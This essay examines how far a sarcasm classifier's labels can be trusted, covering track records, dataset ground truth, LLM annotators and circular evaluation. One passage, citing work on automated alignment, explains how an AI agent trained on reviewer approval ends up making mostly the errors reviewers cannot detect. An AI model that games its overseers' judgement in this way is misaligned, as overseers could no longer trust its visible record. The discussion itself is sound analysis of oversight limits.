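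Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, defend comparing AI systems to experts against a recent attack by Boisseau. They say the comparison was meant to show only that an AI system could be a source of epistemic authority and trust, not that it is an expert, and that being a scientific instrument needn't rule out being an expert. Žliobaitė (2026), in *AI in Science*, describes instruments that learn how to turn data into measurements, and says they challenge classical assumptions about measurement and responsibility. But *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a Virginia Tech thesis, doubts that revising concepts such as testimony to suit AI does much to solve the important questions. That seems right about the bus tweet, because the friend needs to know how often the classifier is right about tweets like hers, whether he calls it an authority or an instrument.

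### From tweets with answers to tweets without

Suppose the people who wrote 1,000 tweets have told the developers whether they were being sarcastic, and the classifier labelled 900 of the tweets correctly. Suppose also that it labelled 50 of the tweets "sarcastic" when three readers all said "sincere", and that it was right about 20 of those 50. The bus tweet belongs with those 50, so 40 per cent is a better estimate than 90 per cent of the chance that its label is right. The 90 per cent figure comes mostly from tweets on which human readers presumably agreed with the classifier.

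Perhaps six of the 50 tweets were about public transport, and the classifier was right about five of them. That gives an estimate of 83 per cent, although it is based on only six tweets. People can describe the process behind any verdict broadly or narrowly, and each description has its own success rate. Broad descriptions include cases that are too different, while narrow ones leave too few cases to count. Philosophers call this the generality problem, and Earl Conee and Richard Feldman pressed it against reliabilism in the 1990s. There is no general rule for choosing a description, but the figure of 90 per cent clearly ignores the important fact that the bus tweet is about public transport.

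All of these groups also leave out tweets whose authors never replied, including the one about the bus. Whether this matters depends on why people don't reply. The remaining tweets would be a fair sample if a mail provider had lost a random tenth of the developers' messages, but not if bitter people delete their accounts more often than contented ones. Survey researchers sometimes look for clues about people who never reply by comparing those who answer at once with those who answer only after several reminders. If the classifier were right about 92 per cent of tweets from people who replied promptly, 86 per cent from those who needed one reminder and 79 per cent from those who needed three, it would be reasonable to expect a lower figure for people who never reply.

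The astronomer's record raises this worry less, because we know roughly why her predictions succeed, and the moon moves the same way whether or not anyone is watching. The classifier's users don't know why its labels are usually right, so they can't tell whether the same explanation covers the bus tweet. The classifier may detect mockery, or it may rely on the fact that people who write "so glad" in the evening tend to be complaining. Either method would produce a good record, but only detecting mockery would help with an author who posts in the evening and means it. Opacity therefore matters more than reliabilists might hope. People can do without an explanation for the kinds of cases they have tested, but they need some idea of why a method works to judge how far beyond those cases it will keep working.

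There is also reason to expect the untested cases to be worse. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) discuss AI agents that do safety research for humans to review. They distinguish crisp tasks, where people can verify success, from fuzzy ones, which lack clear criteria. On some fuzzy tasks, human judgement is systematically flawed. If developers train an agent to win reviewers' approval on those tasks, its remaining errors will mostly be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch.

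Suppose reviewers can recognise a wrong label on 900 of 1,000 tweets but not on the other 100, which are deadpan. An early version of a classifier mislabels 80 of the 900 and 20 of the 100. The developers correct the errors reviewers notice until only four of the 900 are wrong. If this training doesn't affect the deadpan tweets, the classifier still mislabels 20 of them.

| | Wrong labels reviewers can recognise | Wrong labels they can't | Accuracy reviewers see | Accuracy on deadpan tweets |
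|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early version | 80 of 900 | 20 of 100 | 91.1% | 80% |
| Later version | 4 of 900 | 20 of 100 | 99.6% | 80% |

The later version is better overall. But its visible record has become a much worse guide to how well it judges deadpan tweets, and reviewers will miss five in six of its remaining errors.

This argument is strongest when developers train a classifier on readers' approval. If they train it on authors' own labels, they can still use a deadpan tweet to correct it when the tweet's author has replied. What it learns from those tweets might carry over to tweets without replies. Bowkis and colleagues consider the same hope for research agents, and point out that nobody can measure how well a skill has carried over to a task if nobody can evaluate performance on that task. Developers would have to predict how well it carries over from a good theory of how such systems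 generalise, which doesn't yet exist.

The friend may reasonably treat the label as evidence that the bus tweet is sarcastic. How much weight he gives it should depend on how often the classifier has been right when readers unanimously disagreed with it. If he knows only that it has "a strong record", he should stay unsure.

### Proofs too long to read

Mathematicians have also had to decide whether to believe a machine whose work they couldn't read through. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. Their proof reduced the problem to well over a thousand arrangements of regions, and a computer did most of the checking.

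The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem changed what mathematicians were willing to call a proof. Until then, a mathematician could go through a proof and see that each step followed. Nobody could do that with this one, so he concluded that belief in the theorem rested partly on evidence about computers, much as belief in physics rests on experiments. He imagined Martian mathematicians who revere a genius called Simon, whose results are so good that they begin to accept "Simon says" as a justification in its own right. The friend who believes the classifier because of its record is in much the same position as the Martians.

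Mathematicians have since found a way to depend less on Simon. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a proof of the theorem in a formal language, and a program called Coq checked every step against fixed rules of logic. People still can't read the whole proof, but they no longer need to trust whoever or whatever found it. They do have to trust Coq, but its core is fairly small and other people can examine it. They also have to make sure that the formal statement means what they think it means.

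That second task still takes human judgement, but the statement of the four-colour theorem is short compared with its proof. If a machine writes a proof in ordinary mathematical prose, there is no such mechanical check, so a mathematician has to read it. The reading matters because, as Bowkis and colleagues mention, language models have produced proofs that look convincing but are wrong.

A label of "sarcastic" has less support than either kind of proof because it comes with nothing to check. Even if the classifier printed a formal argument from "she lost her 7.40 bus and was mocking the announcement" to "the tweet was sarcastic", a checker could confirm only that the conclusion followed. Logic can't settle whether she was mocking anything, which is the point in doubt.

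### Is sarcasm like taste?

Even a judge with a perfect record might be unable to pass on some kinds of judgement to other people. Many philosophers think this about beauty and taste. Richard Wollheim held that judgements of aesthetic value must come from first-hand experience and that, except within narrow limits, one person can't pass them on to another. If a critic you trust tells you that a film is beautiful, you may have good reason to buy a ticket, but it would be odd to assert that it is beautiful before you had seen it.

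Robert Hopkins has distinguished two possible explanations for this. One is that the critic's word can't give you knowledge that the film is beautiful. The other is that it can, but a further norm tells against settling such questions on somebody else's word. If sarcasm worked the same way, either explanation would be a problem for the friend.

Judging sarcasm doesn't seem to work like judging taste. "The soup is delicious, but I haven't tasted it" sounds strange. "Her tweet was sarcastic, but I haven't read it" sounds fine, and the friend could say it after a phone call from somebody at the bus stop. People also accept corrections about sarcasm from authors, whereas a chef can't correct you about whether you enjoyed the soup. We should expect this if sarcasm depends mainly on what the author was doing. The comparison with taste better suits the judgement that the tweet was *funny*. The friend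 could learn from a reliable classifier that the tweet was sarcastic, but would still have to read it to decide whether it was funny.

Hume's essay on taste contains a story, borrowed from *Don Quixote*, that complicates this contrast. Two men taste wine from a cask and call it good, but one says it has a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Everybody laughs at them until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather strap. The people who laughed couldn't taste either flavour, but the key showed that both men had detected something real. So there can be facts for a judge to detect even where people speak of taste. An author's reply about a tweet plays the same role as the key. Nobody can get that reply for the bus tweet, so the friend can only ask how often the same judge has been right about tweets that could be checked.

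### Knowing that she was sarcastic and understanding why

Suppose the friend believes the label because the classifier has an excellent record on very similar tweets. If the tweet was in fact sarcastic, does he know that it was?

Hardwig raises the same question about physics. In 1983 a paper with 99 authors reported an experiment that had found 47 events involving "charmed" particles. No one person could have carried out the experiment, and many of the authors wouldn't have known how their colleagues had arrived at a given number. Hardwig concludes that either people can know things without having the evidence for them, or the community knows what none of its members knows individually. He finds the second perhaps easier to accept, because it preserves the idea that whoever knows something must have the evidence and understand it.

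That option is less attractive with an opaque classifier. Somebody held each piece of the physicists' evidence, even if nobody held all of it, but no person may ever have noticed the feature of the bus tweet that led to the label. If the friend knows that the tweet was sarcastic, he knows it the way he knows the temperature from a thermometer. That seems to be enough for knowledge, but only when the classifier's track record is much better than any described so far.

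The friend still wouldn't understand the tweet. Hardwig imagines hearing from an eminent physicist that a quark is a fundamental particle, without having any idea what a quark is. The friend does know what sarcasm is, but he can't say whether the author was mocking the bus company, the people who had campaigned for the timetable, or her own earlier hopes. Alison Hills, writing about moral questions, says that understanding why includes being able to explain the answer in your own words and to work out the answer in similar cases. The label gives the friend neither ability. If the author had posted "Lovely seats on the new buses too" the next day, he would have had to consult the classifier again.

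How much it matters that someone can't understand a tweet depends on what they want to do with it. A bus company can count complaints without understanding the tweets, provided that the labels are accurate, but anyone who wants to fix the problem an author was complaining about needs to understand what the author meant.

A newer system might print an explanation with its label, such as "she is mocking the company's cheerful announcement". This could help a great deal if the friend could look up the announcement and found that the tweet repeated its wording. But if the system had only the tweet, it may have produced an explanation that readers tend to find convincing, and the friend still wouldn't know whether to tease her about the announcement or offer her a lift to work.

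## What does a label mean once machines supply it?

The friend wants to understand one tweet, but developers usually collect thousands of labels into a dataset, which then serves as the ground truth for the next classifier. If the dataset labels the bus tweet "sarcastic", later researchers may take that as a fact about the tweet without asking where the label came from, as researchers already do with labels from people.

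### Five answers and a consensus

*GoEmotions* (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020) describes a dataset of 58,009 Reddit comments, labelled using 27 emotion categories and a neutral one. Three raters read each comment. If no two of them chose the same emotion, two more read it.

In *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?*, the epidemiologist Kucharski reports that five raters labelled the comment "Good because I've been waiting since September!" in five different ways: excitement and joy; approval and relief; admiration; gratitude; approval and desire. The final dataset keeps any emotion that at least two raters chose, so the official label is "approval", even though three of the five didn't choose it.

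Those three may not have thought "approval" was wrong, because the instructions told raters to pick only emotions they were reasonably confident about. But the label depended a lot on chance. The comment had five raters only because no two of the first three chose the same emotion, so at least one of the two votes for "approval" came from the extra pair. A different pair might have produced "joy", or no label at all.

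The raters had to identify the emotions the writer was expressing, but they couldn't see who the writer was or which forum the comment came from, and nobody asked the writers. One person who replied to Kucharski's essay read the comment as two parts annoyance to one part relief, which would make it much like the bus tweet.

Kucharski found that most individual raters matched the consensus badly. A model that Demszky and colleagues had trained on the consensus had an F-score of 0.46, better than 87 per cent of the raters. Kucharski concludes that the model had at best learned the researchers' rule for combining votes. The model's results on other collections of emotional text support this conclusion, since it did poorly at first and improved only after further training on each one.

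He contrasts these labels with a case from 1907, when Francis Galton found that the average of hundreds of guesses at the weight of an ox was within a pound of the truth. The ox's weight did not depend on the guesses. LIBOR, an interest rate that banks used for decades, was different because it was defined as an average of estimates that banks submitted. Even when some banks submitted false estimates, the published figure was still LIBOR, though it was a bad guide to what banks paid to borrow. "Approval" is like LIBOR if the label records the result of the raters' votes. If it is supposed to record what the writer felt, it is an estimate, like the guesses at the ox's weight, but with no measurement to check it against.

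### Constructed labels can still be wrong

Högberg and colleagues hold that every ground truth is a human construction, and they give several examples besides the mushrooms. In a catalogue of craters on Mars, a crater counted as "fresh" only if it was missing from an earlier image of the same place. Researchers with different images would have made a different list. Another team trained a classifier to sort the Martian surface into 14 kinds of terrain, and it was right 74 per cent of the time. They then merged the 14 kinds into five and trained a new classifier, which was right 92 per cent of the time. Which scheme is correct depends on what people want the labels for, such as choosing where to land a rover.

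In reply to objections, Högberg and colleagues also argue that even a good dataset doesn't just record natural facts, because other choices would have produced a different one. They say experts are not as neutral as sensors, because medical experts disagree with each other and with their own earlier judgements. They add that more data would not make the original choices irrelevant, because collecting it involves choices too. These are good replies to anyone who thinks labels come straight from nature.

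There can still be a fact that the labels get wrong. Högberg and colleagues write that the rule for craters on Mars probably put some "genuinely fresh" ones in the wrong category. That can be true only if the date of an impact doesn't depend on the label, even though people chose the definition and the images.

Högberg and colleagues' position on this point is unclear. Most of their argument is that ground truths could have been different, which a realist can accept. But they also prefer the phrase "constructing sense" to "making sense", because the second suggests a ground truth that already exists separately and only has to be found. That is reasonable if they mean the dataset, which people have to make, but it is hard to believe that the crater was constructed too.

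Developers who label sarcasm also choose which kinds of mockery to count and whether to ask authors or readers. But once they define "sarcastic" as "the author meant it as mockery", their choices don't determine whether a particular tweet is sarcastic, because that depends on what its author meant.

### Learning from disagreement

*The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) argues that researchers lose information when they reduce several people's answers to one label. Plank prefers the word "variation" to "disagreement", which implies that the answers can't all be right. She treats errors, such as lapses of attention, separately. She cites earlier work that found plausible variation in at least a fifth of its data, and she urges researchers to publish every annotator's labels and to score models against the whole spread of answers.

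This is good advice, if only because nobody can recover the votes from a majority label. A tweet that all five readers called sincere looks the same in the dataset as one that only three of them did. But two of five readers might call the bus tweet sarcastic for different reasons, because they know about the 7.40, because they use "sarcastic" broadly, or because they pressed the wrong button. All five could be right in their own terms only if they use the word differently. Readers who know about the 7.40 are better informed than the others. Plank acknowledges that researchers still lack a good way to separate errors from real variation.

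A system can also reproduce every annotator's view without establishing whether the speaker was being sarcastic. *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) describes an entry in the competition that used the sarcasm ratings studied by Jang and Frassinelli. In the prompt it prints, a language model's task is to guess the rating each annotator gave, from 1 to 6. A perfect answer would include the ratings of annotators who had misunderstood the speaker. The prompt also defines sarcasm as remarks that "clearly mean the opposite of what they say", which excludes deadpan sarcasm and the case where the author likes the timetable but is mocking the announcement.

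### Language models as annotators

Researchers increasingly use language models in place of paid annotators. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) repeated 14 labelling tasks from political science, such as spotting negative campaigning or moral rhetoric. Three doctoral students and 13 models labelled 100 texts per task, following the same written rules. The table gives their agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect.

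| | Students with each other | Models with students (all but the oldest model) |
|---|---|---|
| Seven tasks where students agreed more | 0.61 | 0.47 to 0.64 |
| Seven tasks where students agreed less | 0.28 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

The researchers also hired 165 people online, who agreed with the students less than the models did.

Models and students had trouble with the same texts. On the more reliable tasks, the models matched the third student about 89 per cent of the time when the other two students agreed about a text, and 66 per cent when they disagreed. When the researchers rewrote the rules for one task with clearer definitions, agreement among the students rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the recent models also improved, though two small models got worse.

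Nakamura and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement comes from ambiguous texts and rules, and that human labels shouldn't automatically be preferred when a model's differ. The second conclusion is well supported for tasks like theirs, though the students had no training in the tasks and didn't discuss difficult cases. But the results don't show that the shared labels are right. Two groups that miss the same thing will agree, and they may hesitate over the same texts. Clearer rules can settle whether overstatement counts as sarcasm, but a student can't use them to find out whether the woman who wrote about her bus had missed it.

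The researchers suggest reporting counts as a range. Suppose a bus company has 1,000 tweets, of which 150 are clearly sarcastic and 100 are ambiguous. The sarcastic share is 15 per cent if none of the ambiguous tweets is sarcastic and 25 per cent if all of them are, so the company can report "15 to 25 per cent" without deciding any ambiguous case. To find the ambiguous tweets cheaply, it can look for those on which several models disagree and have people check a random sample. The range would still miss deadpan tweets that all the models and checkers take as sincere.

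Sarcasm seems to be harder for both people and models than most of these tasks. For *Comparing large language models and human annotators in latent content analysis*, Bojić, Zagovora and colleagues (2025) had 33 people, most with doctorates, and eight versions of language models rate 100 short texts. Both people and models were fairly consistent about whether a text was positive or negative, but inconsistent about sarcasm. The models are old now, but the sentences may also have contributed to the inconsistency. The researchers intended "You've really outdone yourself this time" as heavily sarcastic, but somebody admiring a homemade birthday cake might say it sincerely. The researchers had written or adapted the sentences for the study, so there was no speaker to ask.

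*Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) reports a similar result for evaluative language. Agreement was too low to trust either human or machine labels for training a classifier, although the annotators weren't native English speakers and the guidelines were unclear about whether to count implied evaluations. Scores against such uncertain labels are hard to interpret. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that a human expert's score also drops when the ground truth is uncertain, so matching the expert's low score doesn't show that a model has expertise.

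Some projects use both human and machine annotators. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Sarcastic Speech Annotation in Sarcasm Detection* (2025), GPT-4o and Llama 3 label transcribed speech, and people then decide the cases where the models disagree. GPT-4o had an F-score of 67.47 out of 100, and the two sizes of Llama had 63.59 and 61.52. This saves a lot of labour, but if people check only those cases, any sarcasm that both models miss will enter the dataset unchecked as "not sarcastic".

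### When a model writes the answer key

A column of model-made labels records the model's output. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026) used the model Llama-3.3-70B to measure sentiment in news articles, and no person checked the results. The limitations section is unusually frank about this, describing the measure as "Llama-extracted sentiment" and warning that the data omit any sentiment that a reader would notice but the model did not return. By the same standard, the entry for the bus tweet should read "labelled sarcastic by version 3".

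Using such a column to score other models causes problems, as Soboroff (2024) explains for search engines in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*. He works at NIST, the American standards institute, which runs a long-standing competition in which people judge whether the documents an engine returns are relevant to a query. He argues that a score measures a system against the answer key, "not with respect to the universe", and that you could equally score the key against the system. No system can score higher than the key, so if a model wrote the key, the scores can't show that another system is better than that model.

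Suppose 1,000 people have each told us what they meant by a tweet they wrote, and an old model labels 850 of the tweets correctly. A related model also labels 850 correctly and shares 140 of its 150 mistakes with the old model. A better model labels 950 correctly, and its 50 mistakes are all among the old model's 150.

| | Agreement with the old model's labels | Agreement with the authors |
|---|---|---|
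| Old model | 100% | 85% |
| Its sibling | 98% | 85% |
| Better model | 90% | 95% |

Developers who used the old model's labels as ground truth would rank the best model last. They would have no reason to suspect a mistake, because the scores would look like any other test results. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) warned that a model judged by its own labels could appear perfect, and *Judging the Judges* (2025) calls the practice "circular evaluation".

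Soboroff had met a version of this problem before language models. In 2001 he and two colleagues replaced the human judgements with documents picked at random from those the engines had returned. The best engines then looked like the worst. Other researchers worked out that the test penalised any engine for finding documents that the others didn't.

Human answer keys have a ceiling too, as Soboroff accepts. He thinks that "superhuman" scores against a human key are measurement error, unless the people taking the test are different from the people who wrote the answers. *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024) argues that human judgements are still privileged because humans make them, and that only humans can supply a gold standard for usefulness. This is plausible for search engines, since their purpose is to be useful to people, but the argument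 is weaker for intended sarcasm. An annotator who has never met the author of the bus tweet has no special access to what she meant and is guessing, just as the classifier is.

It matters more whether the source of the answer key has information that the systems under test lack. Soboroff therefore makes an exception for models with extra information about the right answers. A model given the tweet authors' replies could reasonably write the key for models given only the tweets.

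Good documentation can show readers that a score is circular, though it can't make the score informative. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined how 1,603 papers on language technology describe 2,667 human annotation tasks. Authors reported how they recruited annotators for about 90 per cent of the tasks, but mentioned training for only 19 per cent and language proficiency for 24 per cent. A language model extracted these figures from the papers, so they are approximate. Its agreement with labels that people had settled through discussion (0.61) was similar to the agreement between individual people (0.59). Readers can check any of its labels against the original paper.

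For machine labels, Kunilovskaya and colleagues want papers to report the exact model and version, the prompt and decision rules, how much context the model was given, its sampling settings, and how the researchers validated its output. The version matters because a company can change a model without telling anyone. A note on the bus tweet might record that version 3 was given only the words of the tweet, and that it had been right about 20 of the 50 tweets on which all three readers disagreed with it. A later researcher could then see how little the label can be trusted on its own.

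### Correcting the answer key

People sometimes change an answer key because a model disagrees with it. Kucharski mentions CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI systems can reproduce the results of published research. Claude Opus 4.5 did well on it, and its score rose further because its answers had exposed errors in the human-made grading. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems in which automatic tests decide whether a solution works. The audit examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 per cent had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. In June the research organisation Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, after finding errors in 42 per cent of them.

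People accepted these corrections because they could check them without relying on a model. A programmer can run the rejected solution and see that it solves the problem. A mathematician can redo the calculation, and the person who wrote the wrong answer can usually see the mistake. An answer key that people can correct in this way is also hard to describe as purely a construction, because they are correcting it to match something.

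If a classifier's output contradicts the label "sincere" on an old tweet, asking the author is the closest equivalent to running the program. Other evidence is sometimes enough, as with the "Dontcha love Twitter" text that its author seems to have mislabelled. Similarly, a forgotten message about the 7.40 might persuade the three readers.

Soboroff cites research suggesting that people trust computers more than they should, so annotators who change their minds after seeing the model's label may be deferring to it rather than correcting a mistake. Developers could test for this by showing annotators the opposite of the model's label on some tweets. If annotators accepted the reversed labels just as often, their agreement could not serve as a check on the model.

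For many tweets there is no author to ask and no other evidence, so changing "sincere" to "sarcastic" would only exchange one guess for another. The dataset could record these tweets as "unknown" instead. That would at least avoid the problem with the mushroom dataset, whose users can no longer tell which mushrooms were poisonous and which were of unknown edibility.

### "I meant it"

Suppose the woman who wrote the bus tweet notices that the platform kept it off its page of travellers' praise. She writes to complain: "I meant it. I collected signatures for the Sunday service."

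If a staff member only rereads the tweet, the appeal adds one more reader's guess. It adds even less if the platform passes the tweet to a second model trained on the first one's labels. A useful review would consider evidence the classifier didn't have, such as the petition with the author's name on it. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires most online platforms to let users contest decisions to remove or hide their posts, and platforms may not decide those complaints by automated means alone. This guarantees that a person is involved, but not that the person has more information than the classifier had.

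The author might be lying. Somebody who wanted to see her joke on the company's praise page would also write "I meant it." The platform should ask for more proof when a mistake would do more harm. One sarcastic tweet among the praise does little harm, so the platform could take authors at their word. It would need to be more careful with a threat whose author says he was joking.

An English case shows that an institution may not treat the author's intention as the main question. In 2010 Paul Chambers, whose local airport had closed because of snow, tweeted that he would blow it "sky high" if it didn't reopen in time for his trip. A court convicted him of sending a menacing message. In 2012 the High Court overturned the conviction, largely because people who saw the tweet wouldn't have found it threatening. The judges were applying a law about menacing messages, so they had good reason to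 consider how readers would take the tweet. A platform that removes mockery from a praise page could choose the same standard and reject the bus author's appeal even if it believed her. Like Hart's scorer, the platform can make its ruling final, but it shouldn't tell her that she was being sarcastic.

If platforms also use successful appeals as new ground truth, they will learn only about sincere tweets mistaken for sarcastic ones. Suppose the classifier keeps 1,000 tweets off the page, 100 of them sincere, and lets 9,000 through, 300 of them sarcastic. Perhaps 40 of the sincere authors appeal and win, but no one appeals when a sarcastic tweet is let through. The platform therefore finds only 40 of its 400 mistakes. Training the classifier on those 40 would probably make it accept more sarcastic tweets as sincere.

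A better record of the bus tweet would keep the classifier's label ("sarcastic"), the author's statement ("sincere") and the platform's decision ("restored") in separate columns, so that a researcher could choose the one that answered her question. If the platform overwrote the classifier's label with its own decision, she couldn't find out that the classifier had labelled the tweet sarcastic.

### Writing for the classifier

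After winning her appeal, the author may decide never to begin a tweet with "So glad" again. The philosopher Ian Hacking called this a looping effect. People who learn how others classify them may change what they do, and what was true of the group may then stop being true. One of his main examples was multiple personality. As the diagnosis spread in the 1970s and 1980s, patients began to show many more personalities than earlier cases had, and psychiatrists revised their descriptions to fit. Hacking contrasted such "interactive" kinds with "indifferent" ones, such as quarks, which don't change in response to being classified.

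A tweet is indifferent in this sense, but the person who writes it can react to its label. Suppose 1,000 people start tweets about buses with "So glad", 700 of them sarcastically, and the classifier labels all 1,000 sarcastic. It is right 70 per cent of the time. Then 200 of the 300 sincere people get tired of being left off the praise page and switch to "Really pleased". Of the 800 who still write "So glad", 700 are sarcastic, so the classifier is now right 87.5 per cent of the time for this group. Its labels have become more accurate because people reacted to them, even though the software hasn't changed.

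The opposite could happen if the sarcastic authors adapted instead. If 500 of the 700 found other wording to get their jokes onto the page, only 200 of the remaining 500 "So glad" tweets would be sarcastic, and the classifier would label only 40 per cent of them correctly. Developers who trained the next version on the old labels would pass on a rule that no longer worked.

This is the most realistic way for a classifier to influence what is sarcastic, but it changes only what people write and mean later, not what the author meant by the original bus tweet. A newcomer who hasn't heard of the classifier can still write "So glad" and mean it.

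Authors can also try to help the classifier by adding "genuinely" or "not being sarcastic". These phrases would help readers too, until sarcastic authors started using them.
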